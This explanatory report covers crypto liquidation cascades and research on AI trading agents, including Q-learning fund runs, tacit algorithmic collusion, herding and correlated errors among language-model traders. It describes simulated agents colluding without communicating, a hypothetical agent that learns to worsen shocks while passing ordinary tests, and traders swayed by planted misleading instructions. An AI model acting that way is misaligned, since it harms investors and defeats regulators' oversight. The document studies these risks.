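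Comparisons with earlier events are no more reliable. NewsBTC called this event more than nine times larger than any before it, but Galaxy put the previous record, in April 2021, at about $10bn, roughly half the size of this one. The best evidence covers only 12 minutes on one exchange, Hyperliquid, whose public records show $2.1bn of liquidations between 21:16 and 21:27.

### What happens when a market maker loses its hedge

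A market maker that buys a falling token usually protects itself by shorting the token's perpetual futures. Suppose it buys 1,000 tokens at $100 and shorts 1,000 contracts at the same price. If the price falls to $87, it loses $13,000 on the tokens and gains $13,000 on the contracts, so it can afford to keep buying.

The exchange ranks the market maker's short position as very profitable because it ignores the tokens the firm holds elsewhere. If the exchange closes the short at $89.10, the market maker gains $10,900 on it, which leaves the firm $2,100 worse off. More importantly, every further $1 fall in the token's price now costs the firm $1,000. It can sell the tokens or open a new short, but both add to the selling. It also has good reason to cancel its offers to buy, because it can no longer count on keeping a hedge for anything it buys.

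A market maker that expects auto-deleveraging may leave the market before it happens. In Chitra's model, traders who expect heavy losses from auto-deleveraging withdraw their offers, which makes liquidations more costly and forces the exchange to take more from traders with profitable positions. Expecting losses can therefore help cause them, as in the payment game, where banks wait because they expect others to wait.

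Evidence that this happened on 10 October is indirect. The effective number of firms had already fallen to 2.8 by the 21:00 reading, 16 minutes before Hyperliquid's first recorded round of auto-deleveraging, so the closures can't have caused the initial withdrawal there, though they may have delayed buyers' return. Chitra also notes that Hyperliquid had lost nearly half its open interest, the total value of outstanding positions, by late November, while Binance had recovered. Critics blamed the auto-deleveraging, but customers could have had other reasons to leave.

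Hyperliquid probably closed more than it needed to. Chitra estimates that the exchange took $60.1m of profit from winning traders when $15.1m would have covered the price gaps on the positions it closed. Under its ranking, the hardest-hit trader in each round took a cut of about 75% on average, compared with about 12% if the exchange had spread the closures in proportion to position size. These estimates rely on incomplete public records and assume that prices would have moved the same way without the closures. That assumption fails if the closures drove out buyers, which can happen in the model.

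### The dispute over the cause

Much of the criticism was about how Binance priced collateral. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports that Binance valued tokens such as USDe from trades on its own exchange instead of from deeper markets elsewhere. Suppose a trader deposits 10,000 USDe and buys $50,000 of bitcoin futures, and bitcoin then falls 14%. The trader loses $7,000. If Binance values USDe at a dollar, the trader still has $3,000 and keeps the position. But if Binance values it at $0.65, the deposit is worth $6,500, which is less than the loss, and Binance's program liquidates the position even though USDe still trades at about a dollar elsewhere.

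For this reason, Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly blamed Binance for USDe's fall. The law firm Seward & Kissel argued in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that an index drawn from several exchanges might have changed the outcome. Binance later accepted part of the criticism. According to a summary of Binance's findings carried by MEXC, another exchange, the index had given too much weight to Binance's own order books. Binance says it has since improved its use of prices from other exchanges. It paid more than $328m in compensation but denied liability for traders' losses.

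The pricing error hurt traders who had posted these tokens as collateral and probably prolonged the selling on Binance, but it came too late to cause the steepest part of the crash. Qureshi himself pointed out that bitcoin reached its low about 30 minutes before USDe fell sharply, and MEXC reports the same. Binance says that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before its index went wrong at 21:36. Outsiders can't verify that figure, but Amberdata's is similar. It counted $6.93bn of liquidations between 20:50 and 21:30 and about $1bn in the eight hours before, together roughly 80% of its 14-hour total.

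The same objection applies to a claim by Star Xu, the head of OKX, that CoinGecko reports and Binance disputes. Xu blamed a Binance campaign that offered high returns on USDe. He said the campaign led traders to borrow against the token, buy more of it and borrow again. Such loops would help explain why USDe fell so far once it began to fall, but not why bitcoin fell first.

Binance's technical failures also began too late to start the crash. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* acknowledges brief failures after 21:18, almost half an hour after the tariff post. These failures matter more for the fall in USDe's price on Binance. Anyone who could buy USDe there at $0.65 and sell it elsewhere for a dollar would have made more than 50%, so a gap that lasted for minutes suggests that arbitrageurs couldn't move their money or were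 afraid to try. Problems with transfers between accounts lasted throughout the period when USDe was at its lowest. Blockchain congestion also slowed transfers between exchanges. As in the Flash Crash, a market lost its outside buyers when its link to other markets failed.

Binance's explanation, which Cryptonewz (2026) summarizes, is that bad news hit a market with more than $100bn of outstanding bitcoin derivatives and rapidly thinning order books. Binance benefits from this explanation because it places the blame elsewhere. Galaxy reached a similar conclusion, but it discloses a financial interest in both Binance and Hyperliquid.

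*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) gives this account some independent support. It compares seven crashes and classes October 2025 as starting from an outside shock, because prices didn't show the statistical signs of a gradual build-up. This classification describes the price pattern and doesn't establish the cause. The study also reports that each forced sale led to less than one more on average ("subcritical branching"). That corresponds to a feedback gain below 1, which fits a crash that began with outside news.

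The size of a crash depends on more than the news that triggers it. A tariff announcement in February 2025 led to only $2.2bn of liquidations, according to NewsBTC. The October threat may have been more alarming, but differences in leverage and market depth probably mattered too. One trader completed a $400m bet against bitcoin a minute before Trump's post, which raised suspicions of inside knowledge. Galaxy could not establish whether the trader had any, and judged the position too small to have caused the crash.

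The remedy is also disputed. The lending program Aave valued USDe the same as another dollar token, USDT, and so avoided liquidations based on Binance's price. Galaxy objects that a fixed price would hide a real loss if the issuer failed. A price index drawn from several exchanges is a reasonable compromise, since it would have stayed near a dollar on 10 October but would fall if buyers everywhere lost confidence in USDe.

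### 12 March 2020: auctions with too few bidders

An earlier failure had shown that automatic liquidation depends on buyers being able to reach the market. MakerDAO runs a lending program on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers deposit ether and receive Dai, a token meant to be worth a dollar. If the ether loses too much value, the lending program auctions it to other programs, called keepers, which bid in Dai.

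In March 2020 ether lost more than half its value in about 36 hours. The rush to trade congested the blockchain, and the fees for using it rose sharply. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that only about four keepers were active when the program started 4,447 auctions. One had technical trouble, one ran out of Dai, and two bid almost nothing. According to ForkLog, such bids won 1,462 auctions and $8.325m of ether. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* explains that some borrowers lost all their collateral. The program ended up about 5.4m Dai short. MakerDAO covered nearly all of this by creating and selling more of its governance token, MKR, at the expense of existing holders. It found too little evidence to say whether anyone had planned the low bids.

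### Markets with clearinghouses and closing hours

The first half of the loop can occur in any market where lenders enforce margin requirements, and it probably occurred among the quantitative funds in August 2007. Traders with lower leverage can withstand larger price falls, though. At a leverage of 125, a 0.8% fall wipes out a trader's collateral, while at a leverage of ten it takes a 10% fall.

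A clearinghouse handles the second half, sharing out the losses, differently. Its members are known firms that have signed contracts and contributed to a common fund, so it can let trading continue while it works out who owes what. Some clearinghouses can also reduce winners' gains as a last resort, but people usually make that decision, and courts can review it afterwards. Chitra and colleagues argue that crypto exchanges can't wait, because customers are often anonymous and can withdraw their money quickly. If an exchange announced a loss without saying who would bear it, every customer would have a reason to withdraw before the others did.

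The same problem can arise when people make the decisions. In March 2022 a steep rise in nickel prices threatened to exhaust the resources that protected the London Metal Exchange against defaults. The exchange suspended trading and canceled trades, which cost some traders profits they thought they had made.

When a market closes, traders have time to find money and check the news. Trump's post came at 4:50 pm in New York, 50 minutes after regular share trading had ended for the weekend, so most shareholders couldn't trade there until Monday. Crypto markets stayed open, and traders had minutes to add collateral. But sell orders can build up while a market is closed, as they did before the openings of 19 October 1987 and 24 August 2015. A pause helps if buyers use it to prepare, but it does little for a trader whose lender can still liquidate the position at a price from another open market.

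## Experiments with trading algorithms that learn

The programs in the earlier cases followed rules that people had written, so a portfolio insurer could work out in advance how much its program would sell after a 5% fall. A learning program is given a goal, such as profit, and finds its own rule by trial and error, so even its owner may not know what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Economists have begun to study such programs by running several of them together in a simulated market. The programs often end up acting alike although nobody told them to, sometimes at a profit and sometimes at a loss.

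### How Q-learning works

Much of this research uses Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running score, Q, for each action it can take in each situation. After every action it adjusts one score:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action the program took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the next situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the score, and γ sets how much future rewards count.

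Suppose a program has a score of 50 for holding a share. It holds, earns 10, and reaches a situation in which its best action has a score of 60. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the result is worth 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, which is 14 more than the current score. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, to 51.4.

The program updates only the score of the action it took, so it can correct another action's score only by trying that action again. It usually takes the action with the highest score but occasionally picks one at random, which researchers call exploration. They often reduce exploration as training goes on so that the program's behavior settles.

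### A fund that every investor leaves

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with a simulated mutual fund. The article, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, is a European Central Bank bulletin based on their 2025 working paper. Several AI programs own shares in the fund, and each decides independently whether to redeem them for cash. Redeeming brings a small but certain payment. Staying can pay more, but it pays nothing if the fund defaults. The chance of a default depends on the state of the economy, or "fundamentals", and the fund can also fail if too many investors redeem.

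Anand and colleagues ran the experiment once with Q-learning investors and once with large language models.

| Fundamentals | Prediction of economic theory | Q-learning investors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: the fund fails whatever investors do | All redeem | All redeem | Redemptions are at their highest |
| Intermediate: the fund fails only if enough investors redeem | Either all redeem or all stay | All redeem | Some redeem and some stay |
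| Strong: the fund survives even if everyone redeems | All stay | All redeem | All stay |

The Q-learning investors redeem even from a strong fund because of the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

An invented example shows how the formula produces this. Redeeming always pays $1. Staying pays $1.20 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice, worth $1.08 on average. Suppose the program correctly scores staying at 1.08 and redeeming at 1, its learning rate is 0.2, and each decision stands alone, so γ is zero. A single default, which pays nothing, lowers the score for staying to 1.08 − 0.2 × 1.08 = 0.864, and the program starts to redeem. While it redeems, it learns nothing new about staying. It would need three good results in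 a row from staying to bring that score back above 1. If it tries staying only once in 100 rounds, that takes about 300 rounds, and if it has stopped exploring, it will keep redeeming forever.

Good luck doesn't mislead the program for nearly as long. If the score for staying is too high, the program keeps staying and soon experiences a default. Most of its lasting mistakes are therefore overly cautious.

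This example has only one investor, which affects how to interpret the experiment. When fundamentals are strong, the fund would survive even if everyone redeemed, so the Q-learning investors pose no threat to each other. Each could have learned to redeem from its own losses, so the mass redemption may have more to do with separate bad experiences of a sound fund than with a bank run. In the intermediate range, the investors do harm each other, because their redemptions can cause failures from which the rest learn to redeem.

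### Language models that disagree

Each language model read a description of the situation and reasoned about it rather than learning from repeated gains and losses, so past defaults could not make it more likely to redeem. The difficulty came in the intermediate range, where the right choice depends on what the other investors do. Anand and colleagues used another language model to read the investors' written reasoning and classify what each one expected of the others. Although the investors were identical and had the same instructions, some expected the others to stay and some expected them to redeem.

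Anand and colleagues attribute the split to economic theory, which allows both outcomes and gives no reason to prefer either. A model's written reasoning may not fully record how it reached its decision. Still, as fundamentals improved, the models' stated expectations shifted toward staying and redemptions fell accordingly, which supports the explanation.

This complicates the worry that identical AI cash managers at different banks would all hold back payments at once. When Aldasoro and Desai gave a language model a numerical probability of incoming money, it gave nearly the same answer every time. Here the models had to predict what others would do, and identical models made different predictions.

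Anand and colleagues then gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamentals. The language models' expectations became more alike, and the models took the same action. Theorists had predicted that different information could produce this agreement. Suppose the fund is sure to fail if fundamentals are below 20. An investor whose estimate is 21 knows that many others have probably seen numbers below 20 and will redeem, so it redeems too. An investor who sees 22 can expect the one at 21 to redeem, and so on upward. Similarly, investors just below the level at which the fund is completely safe expect others to stay, so they stay too, and so on downward. The two lines of reasoning lead to a single threshold, below which investors redeem and above which they stay.

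The private estimates made no difference to the Q-learning investors, whose choices still depended on what had happened to them during training.

The bulletin presents private information as a possible remedy for the language models' unpredictability. But agreement among investors protects the fund only if they agree to stay. A fund that can survive 40% of its investors redeeming will survive if a third of them redeem, but it will fail if they all do.

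### Collusion without an agreement

Programs can also learn to act together profitably. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which learning programs speculate on private information about an asset's value. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had designed them to collude. In a Bank of England speech, *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024) cites an earlier version of the study and reports that in some conditions the programs made almost as much as a full cartel would.

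Informed speculators have a reason to trade less than they would if they competed, because their orders move the price against them. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
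| They compete | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 |
| They collude | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 |
| One cheats | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

If such chances come up regularly, each speculator can buy 3,000 shares as long as the price rises by no more than $6, and go back to 4,000 for a few rounds whenever it rises further. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A cheat gains $2,250 once and then loses $2,000 in each round of punishment, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable unless the cheat cares little about future profits. Dou and co-authors' programs learned this strategy in markets with little noise, where few unrelated trades moved the price.

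The collusion also makes prices less informative. The price moves $8 of the $12 toward the share's true value when the speculators compete, but only $6 when they collude, which leaves investors who rely on the price more misinformed. Hall reports that the study also found lower market liquidity.

A price trigger can't work if other people's trades regularly move the price by several dollars, because cheating then goes unnoticed. The programs still made collusive profits in noisy markets because they had learned to trade too cautiously.

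The hot stove effect explains how that can happen. Suppose both speculators are competing, and unrelated buying adds $6 to the price. A program that bought 4,000 shares loses $8,000. With a learning rate of 0.2, its score for orders of that size falls from 16,000 to 11,200. An order for 3,000 shares would earn $15,000 on average while its rival buys 4,000, so if the program's score for the smaller order is close to that average, it switches. Bad luck can also lower its score for small orders, but they lose less when the price jumps, so it abandons large ones more often. If both programs drift toward smaller orders, they end up trading the amounts a cartel would have chosen, although neither has any strategy for dealing with the other.

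In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2026) studied learning programs that act as market makers. The programs charged more than they needed to cover their losses to better-informed clients, but the excess shrank as more programs competed.

One reason a learning program might fail to undercut its rivals is that its results are noisy. Suppose a share is worth either $104 or $96. Informed clients buy mostly when it is worth $104, so the shares that market makers sell are worth $101 on average. Two market makers both quote $103 and share the clients, so each earns an average of $1 per client who arrives. If one cuts its price to $102.50, it wins every client and earns an average of $1.50 per client, but it loses $1.50 in the five sales out of eight when the share is worth $104. A program that tries the lower price will therefore probably lose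 money the first time and may learn to avoid undercutting.

### Who has a reason to fix it

Anand and colleagues distinguish the "win-win" coordination in studies of collusion from the "lose-lose" coordination of their fund investors. Excessive caution can cause both. Programs that become too cautious lose money as fund investors because they leave when staying would have been better, but they make money as speculators or market makers because competing less hard raises everyone's profit.

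The difference affects whether the problem would last in a real market. A firm has strong reason to retrain a program that redeems from sound funds, because those redemptions leave it earning less than its rivals. But if its program profits by quoting wide spreads, the firm may never ask where the profits come from, and it would have little reason to object if it did. Clients and regulators would have to notice the problem instead, and there would be no agreement or message between the firms for them to find.

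New traders might still reduce collusion by competing with the colluders. In the two-speculator example, a third trader with the same information could buy another 3,000 shares while the other two keep their collusive orders unchanged. It would earn $9,000 and push the price to within $3 of the share's true value. The simplest simulations exclude this possibility because they use a fixed group of programs. Entry is a weaker check on collusion when the information is hard to get or trading requires expensive technology.

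### Whether the results would hold in real markets

Learning takes a long time. In the best-known study of collusion among programs that price goods, published by Calvano and co-authors in 2020, the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one round a minute, 500,000 rounds would take about five years of US share trading, and few market conditions last that long. At one round a second, they would take about a month. A firm can train its program in a simulation before it trades with real money, but the simulated rivals may not behave like real ones. That is a serious problem for price-trigger strategies, which work only if rivals respond to the same signal. It matters less for the hot stove effect, because a program can learn to be too cautious on its own.

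The results can also depend on the learning settings. In the fund example, a program with a learning rate of 0.2 left after one default. With a rate of 0.01, it would take eight defaults in a row, or an unusually dense cluster of them, to bring the score for staying below 1. A slow learner would stay in the fund most of the time, but once it left, it would take much longer to recover. More exploration also helps, but it causes the firm real losses. Anyone applying the bulletin's result to real investors would need to know how fast their programs learn and how often they explore.

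Simulations with a few identical programs probably overstate collusion. If ten speculators share the cartel's 6,000 shares equally, each earns $3,600, and one that cheats can triple its profit for that round. With only two speculators, cheating raises profit by just an eighth. Colliard and co-authors similarly found that markups shrink with more market makers. Dou and co-authors' results are more robust in one respect, because the collusive profits persisted when the amount of noise changed, though through a different mechanism. Having many programs offers less protection against the hot stove effect than against collusion, since the effect can occur in each program independently. But programs with different learning rates and histories would leave the fund at different times, making a sudden run less likely.

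It is also unclear how widely Q-learning is used in real markets. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, but most machine learning does not learn by trial and error as Q-learning does. Hall mentions a survey by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, which found that firms trading with their own money used machine learning widely, but mostly in simple statistical forms such as linear regression, to analyze things like the state of the order book. Most thought reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, was promising for the future. The experiments are therefore better evidence of possible problems than of current ones.

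### Jonathan Hall's warnings

Jonathan Hall is a former trader and an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In a May 2024 speech, he asked what would happen if deep neural networks, the technology behind large language models, chose and carried out trading strategies themselves. He stressed that he was describing future risks and had seen nothing of the kind in markets. He used two imaginary programs to make his argument.

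The algorithm Hall called Val estimates what an asset is worth and buys it when the price is below that estimate. If Val does this better than people, investors move their money to programs like it and human traders leave. Prices become more accurate in ordinary times. But as more money follows the same strategy, returns shrink, and firms borrow more to keep their profits up, as the quantitative funds did before August 2007. Hall compared this with the years before 1998, when banks and funds rushed to copy the mathematical methods of Long-Term Capital Management.

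He also feared that Val could be brittle. Researchers had shown in 2014 that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mistake a panda for a gibbon with great confidence. A tiny change in prices might likewise turn a buy signal into a sell signal, and nobody could easily tell an error from a real discovery.

Hall admitted that a market of such programs might be as diverse as a market of people if firms trained them on different data and for different time horizons. He guessed that diversity would increase at first and then decline, as firms settled on the best design and had no financial reason to pay for another. The overlap among the quantitative funds' portfolios in 2007 gives this guess some support.

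The program Hall called Flo gives little weight to what assets are worth and tries to predict what other traders will do. Because it learns alongside similar programs, he expected it to find collusive strategies, and he cited the simulations by Dou and co-authors as evidence. He also thought it might learn that turmoil is profitable and deliberately make shocks worse.

The feedback formula shows why such a habit would be hard to detect. Suppose Flo has bet on a fall and sells enough to lower the price by 0.5%. If the market's gain is 0.5, the total fall is 1%, which may not cover Flo's costs. If the gain is 0.9, the same sale leads to a 5% fall. A program that had learned this would behave normally in calm markets and pass an ordinary test. But markets rarely have a gain that high, so a program would get few chances to learn the tactic from real trading. It would also have to buy back its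 position without pushing the price up again. Neither the fund experiment nor the studies of collusion tested whether a program would learn to do this, so this is the most speculative part of Hall's argument.

In response to these fears, he proposed that firms test learning programs alongside one another and search for conditions in which a program makes a shock worse. Tests would have to continue after the program began trading, because it might forget what it had learned or change in response to its rivals. He also suggested training programs on the regulators' rulebook, while checking that they had learned to follow the rules and not just to avoid detection. In a later discussion reported in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, he called financial markets an obvious testing ground for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people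 intend, because markets already have rules for balancing profit against the public good.

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's report for the news service MNI, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He listed herding among the risks to watch. On 11 November 2026 he gave a speech on the subject, "Principals and Agents", at a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity.

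The experiments support these three warnings to different degrees. Simulated programs do collude, at least in small groups. The lower liquidity in Dou and co-authors' market and the wide quotes of Colliard and co-authors' market makers give some support to the warning about liquidity. But these results concern market makers that charge too much every day, which is a different problem from market makers withdrawing in a crisis, as many did in May 2010. The closest evidence on volatility is the fund experiment, in which the programs rushed out together without anyone intending it.

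According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee also examined that month what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information or deal with each other across firms, and warned that they could add to volatility and to pressure on liquidity.

The Bank is looking for more direct evidence. Sarah Breeden, one of its deputy governors, said in a June 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that the Bank, the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank were experimenting with simulations to find out which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding. The fund experiment suggests starting with how agents reach decisions, because investors that learned from their own losses all left a sound fund, while those that reasoned from a description of it stayed.

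## Experiments with language-model traders

Q-learning programs start untrained, so two of them act alike only if they learn similar strategies. Language-model traders at different firms could behave similarly from the first day, because the models are already trained when the firms buy access to them.

Language-model traders may act alike because they use the same model, read the same data or follow the same instructions. If two funds sell a bank's shares after a profit warning, they may share a model that misjudged the warning, or they may use different models that read the same misleading news report. Both funds may also have instructed their models to sell any holding that falls 5%, which would cause the same sales without any misjudgment. Switching one fund to another model would help only if the shared model was the reason. Sharing a model also doesn't guarantee the same action, since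 identical language models disagreed in the European Central Bank's fund experiment.

### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of a model make the same mistakes. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded in a simulated prediction market, where participants bet on which of two answers is right. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a public test about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always fail on the same questions.

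A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of traders and ρ is the correlation of their errors. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are worth 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 forecasters. Adding copies hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. The ten-copy market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

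However, all the copies read the same questions, so the market had little information to combine. Real markets are useful because traders know different things, and the experiment doesn't show how well copies of a model would trade if each had its own information.

Begin and colleagues then compared four small models from different developers. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving each copy of Llama its own role, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the average between different models.

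They attribute much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favor the preferred one. In the Tulu 3 family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Another pair of models showed a larger increase, from 0.18 to 0.64, but random guesses don't correlate, and the model had done little better than guessing before this training.

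These before-and-after figures compare copies of one model, so they may mostly show that preference training makes a model answer the same question more consistently. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, has a similar effect. Begin and colleagues raised Llama's correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 just by lowering its temperature from 1.0 to 0.3. The before-and-after figures don't show whether preference training also makes different companies' models more alike, which would matter more for a market whose firms use several models.

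### A market with a known true value

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market to find out when similar traders do harm. It has one share, whose true value the researchers control. The value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after about a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to $90 after two-thirds.

Language-model traders see the current price, recent prices, their own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. They decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. Noise traders buy and sell random amounts, and a market maker quotes prices with a fixed spread of 0.5%. After each round, the price changes according to the rule

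new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

where δ is large in a thin market and small in a deep one. The main measure is tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

Each simulated market used only one language model, and the researchers ran each setting five times. For all three models, tracking error fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. The table gives the results for markets with no noise traders left.

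| Model | Shares traded per $1 of mispricing | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The models that traded more aggressively kept the price closer to the true value. If the share is worth $120 and trades at $100, a trader like Haiku buys 25 shares. If each share bought raises the price by $0.40 (an invented value for δ), the price rises by $10, which closes half the gap.

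The same agreement could do harm in a thinner market. With a δ of 2, those orders would raise the price by $50, to $150. The traders would then each sell 37.5 shares and push it down to $75, so the mispricing would grow from $20 to $30 and then to $45. If λ is the number of shares traded per $1 of mispricing, each round multiplies the mispricing by 1 − δλ. The price overshoots when δλ is above 1. When δλ is above 2, the swings grow until traders run out of cash or shares.

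In a second set of runs, Ross and colleagues found that volatility rose with the language models' share of the market. Some of this volatility is harmless, because a price that tracks an asset's value has to move suddenly when the value does.

### When every trader reads the same false report

In those runs, every trader also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the language models still kept prices closer to the true value than noise traders did. In the misleading version, all eight comments claimed the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one. Tracking error then rose with the language models' share of the market. When every trader was a language model, tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders.

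Suppose again that the share is worth $120 and trades at $100. A trader that cuts the estimate by 27.5% thinks the share is worth $87, so it sells when it should buy. The other traders all make the same error, so adding more of them doesn't cancel it. Noise traders, by contrast, are at least as likely to buy as to sell.

Every order moved the price toward the true value when the comments were generic, but with misleading comments the proportion dropped to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three. A model could score near half without guessing, because a trader who always sells is right whenever the price is too high.

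This experiment was close to a worst case. The comments contained instructions, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions. The comments also reached every trader in every round, and no trader both knew the true value and ignored them. In a real market, a firm with better information could buy the underpriced shares, as long as it had enough money and was able to wait.

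### Whether better models act more alike

The claim in the paper's title rests on another experiment, in which seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's trades explained by the price-value gap and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models.

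If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the average of N models has a variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N.

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 couldn't be diversified away. By this formula, a group of eight models would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent.

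Pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether they came from the same company made no detectable difference, so Ross and colleagues argue that buying models from more companies wouldn't address the main cause of the similarity.

There is little evidence for this. Seven models make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three same-company pairs. A real difference between companies could easily go unnoticed.

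Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a correlated remainder is also not necessarily a mistake. If price trends and analysts' opinions contain useful information, competent traders should respond to them, probably in similar ways. A weak model that misreads the scenarios will give scattered answers that don't correlate with anything. The experiment therefore supports the view that better models respond more alike to the same information, but this similarity is dangerous only when the information is wrong or the market can't absorb their orders.

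Ross and colleagues also split the remainder into a part shared within a model family, a part shared by all traders and a part specific to each trader. Applying this split to the quiz errors in the study by Begin and colleagues gives 0.28 for the model family, 0.40 for all traders and 0.32 for the individual trader. Mixing models would reduce only the model-family part. These figures are illustrative, since they come from quiz errors rather than trades.

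In the simulated market, most of the behavior that all traders shared came from their identical starting portfolios. They ran out of cash or shares at about the same time, whichever model they used. Similar portfolios also linked the quantitative funds in August 2007, although nobody had given them the same model.

### A herding experiment with 32 AI agents

Traders can also act alike because they copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2026) tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

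The participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100 lira, a fictional currency. Each gets a private signal, either white (suggesting 100) or blue (suggesting 0), that is right 70% of the time. They take turns trading, everyone sees the earlier trades, and a market maker adjusts the price after each one. Before each turn, participants say what they would do for each signal. A trader is herding if, after mostly purchases, they would buy regardless of the signal, or if, after mostly sales, they would sell regardless of it.

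Hansen and Lee had language models play all 32 traders. They ran the experiment with four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) and averaged the results. In one version, everybody knows that news has changed the asset's value, and herding is never profitable. In the other, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of news, so it adjusts the price slowly and herding can be profitable.

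| Decision | People, news certain | AI, news certain | People, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herds | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trades against the majority whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Doesn't trade with either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

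The remaining decisions were mistakes or came when earlier purchases and sales were equal. Hansen and Lee estimated the human herding rates with a simulation because the original study didn't report them in this form.

The AI agents never herded, but the professionals rarely did either. The bigger difference was that the professionals often ignored their signals by not trading.

The agents' independence was also partly a mistake. In one session with uncertain news, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. It based both values on the signal alone, ignoring the information in the earlier trades.

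A trader with a signal knows that there has been news and that the others have probably seen signals too, so each purchase multiplies the trader's odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same amount. Three more purchases than sales raise the odds from even to about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal multiplies them by 3/7, which lowers them to 4.9 to 1 and makes the asset worth 83 to the trader. The market maker doubts that there has been any news and multiplies the odds by only 1.17 for each purchase, so the price is 62 and buying is right even with a blue signal.

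When news was uncertain, herding would have been the more profitable choice in about 37% of the AI agents' decisions, but none of the four models herded. Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding was more profitable, as a firm seeking higher profits might. The herding rate rose from zero to 47.4%, and average expected earnings rose from 3.8 lire to 15. These instructions had far more effect than the choice of model. Assigned personalities had little effect, even one described as partly driven by greed and fear.

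Hansen and Lee used these decision rates to simulate longer markets with 100 rounds. With agents told to herd when it was profitable, the price usually reached the true value faster than with the other agents or with people. But the average error didn't fall to zero, because in a few runs the first signals were wrong and later traders followed them. In the worst run the price ended up almost 100 lire from the true value, a danger that a firm would miss if it judged these agents by a typical run.

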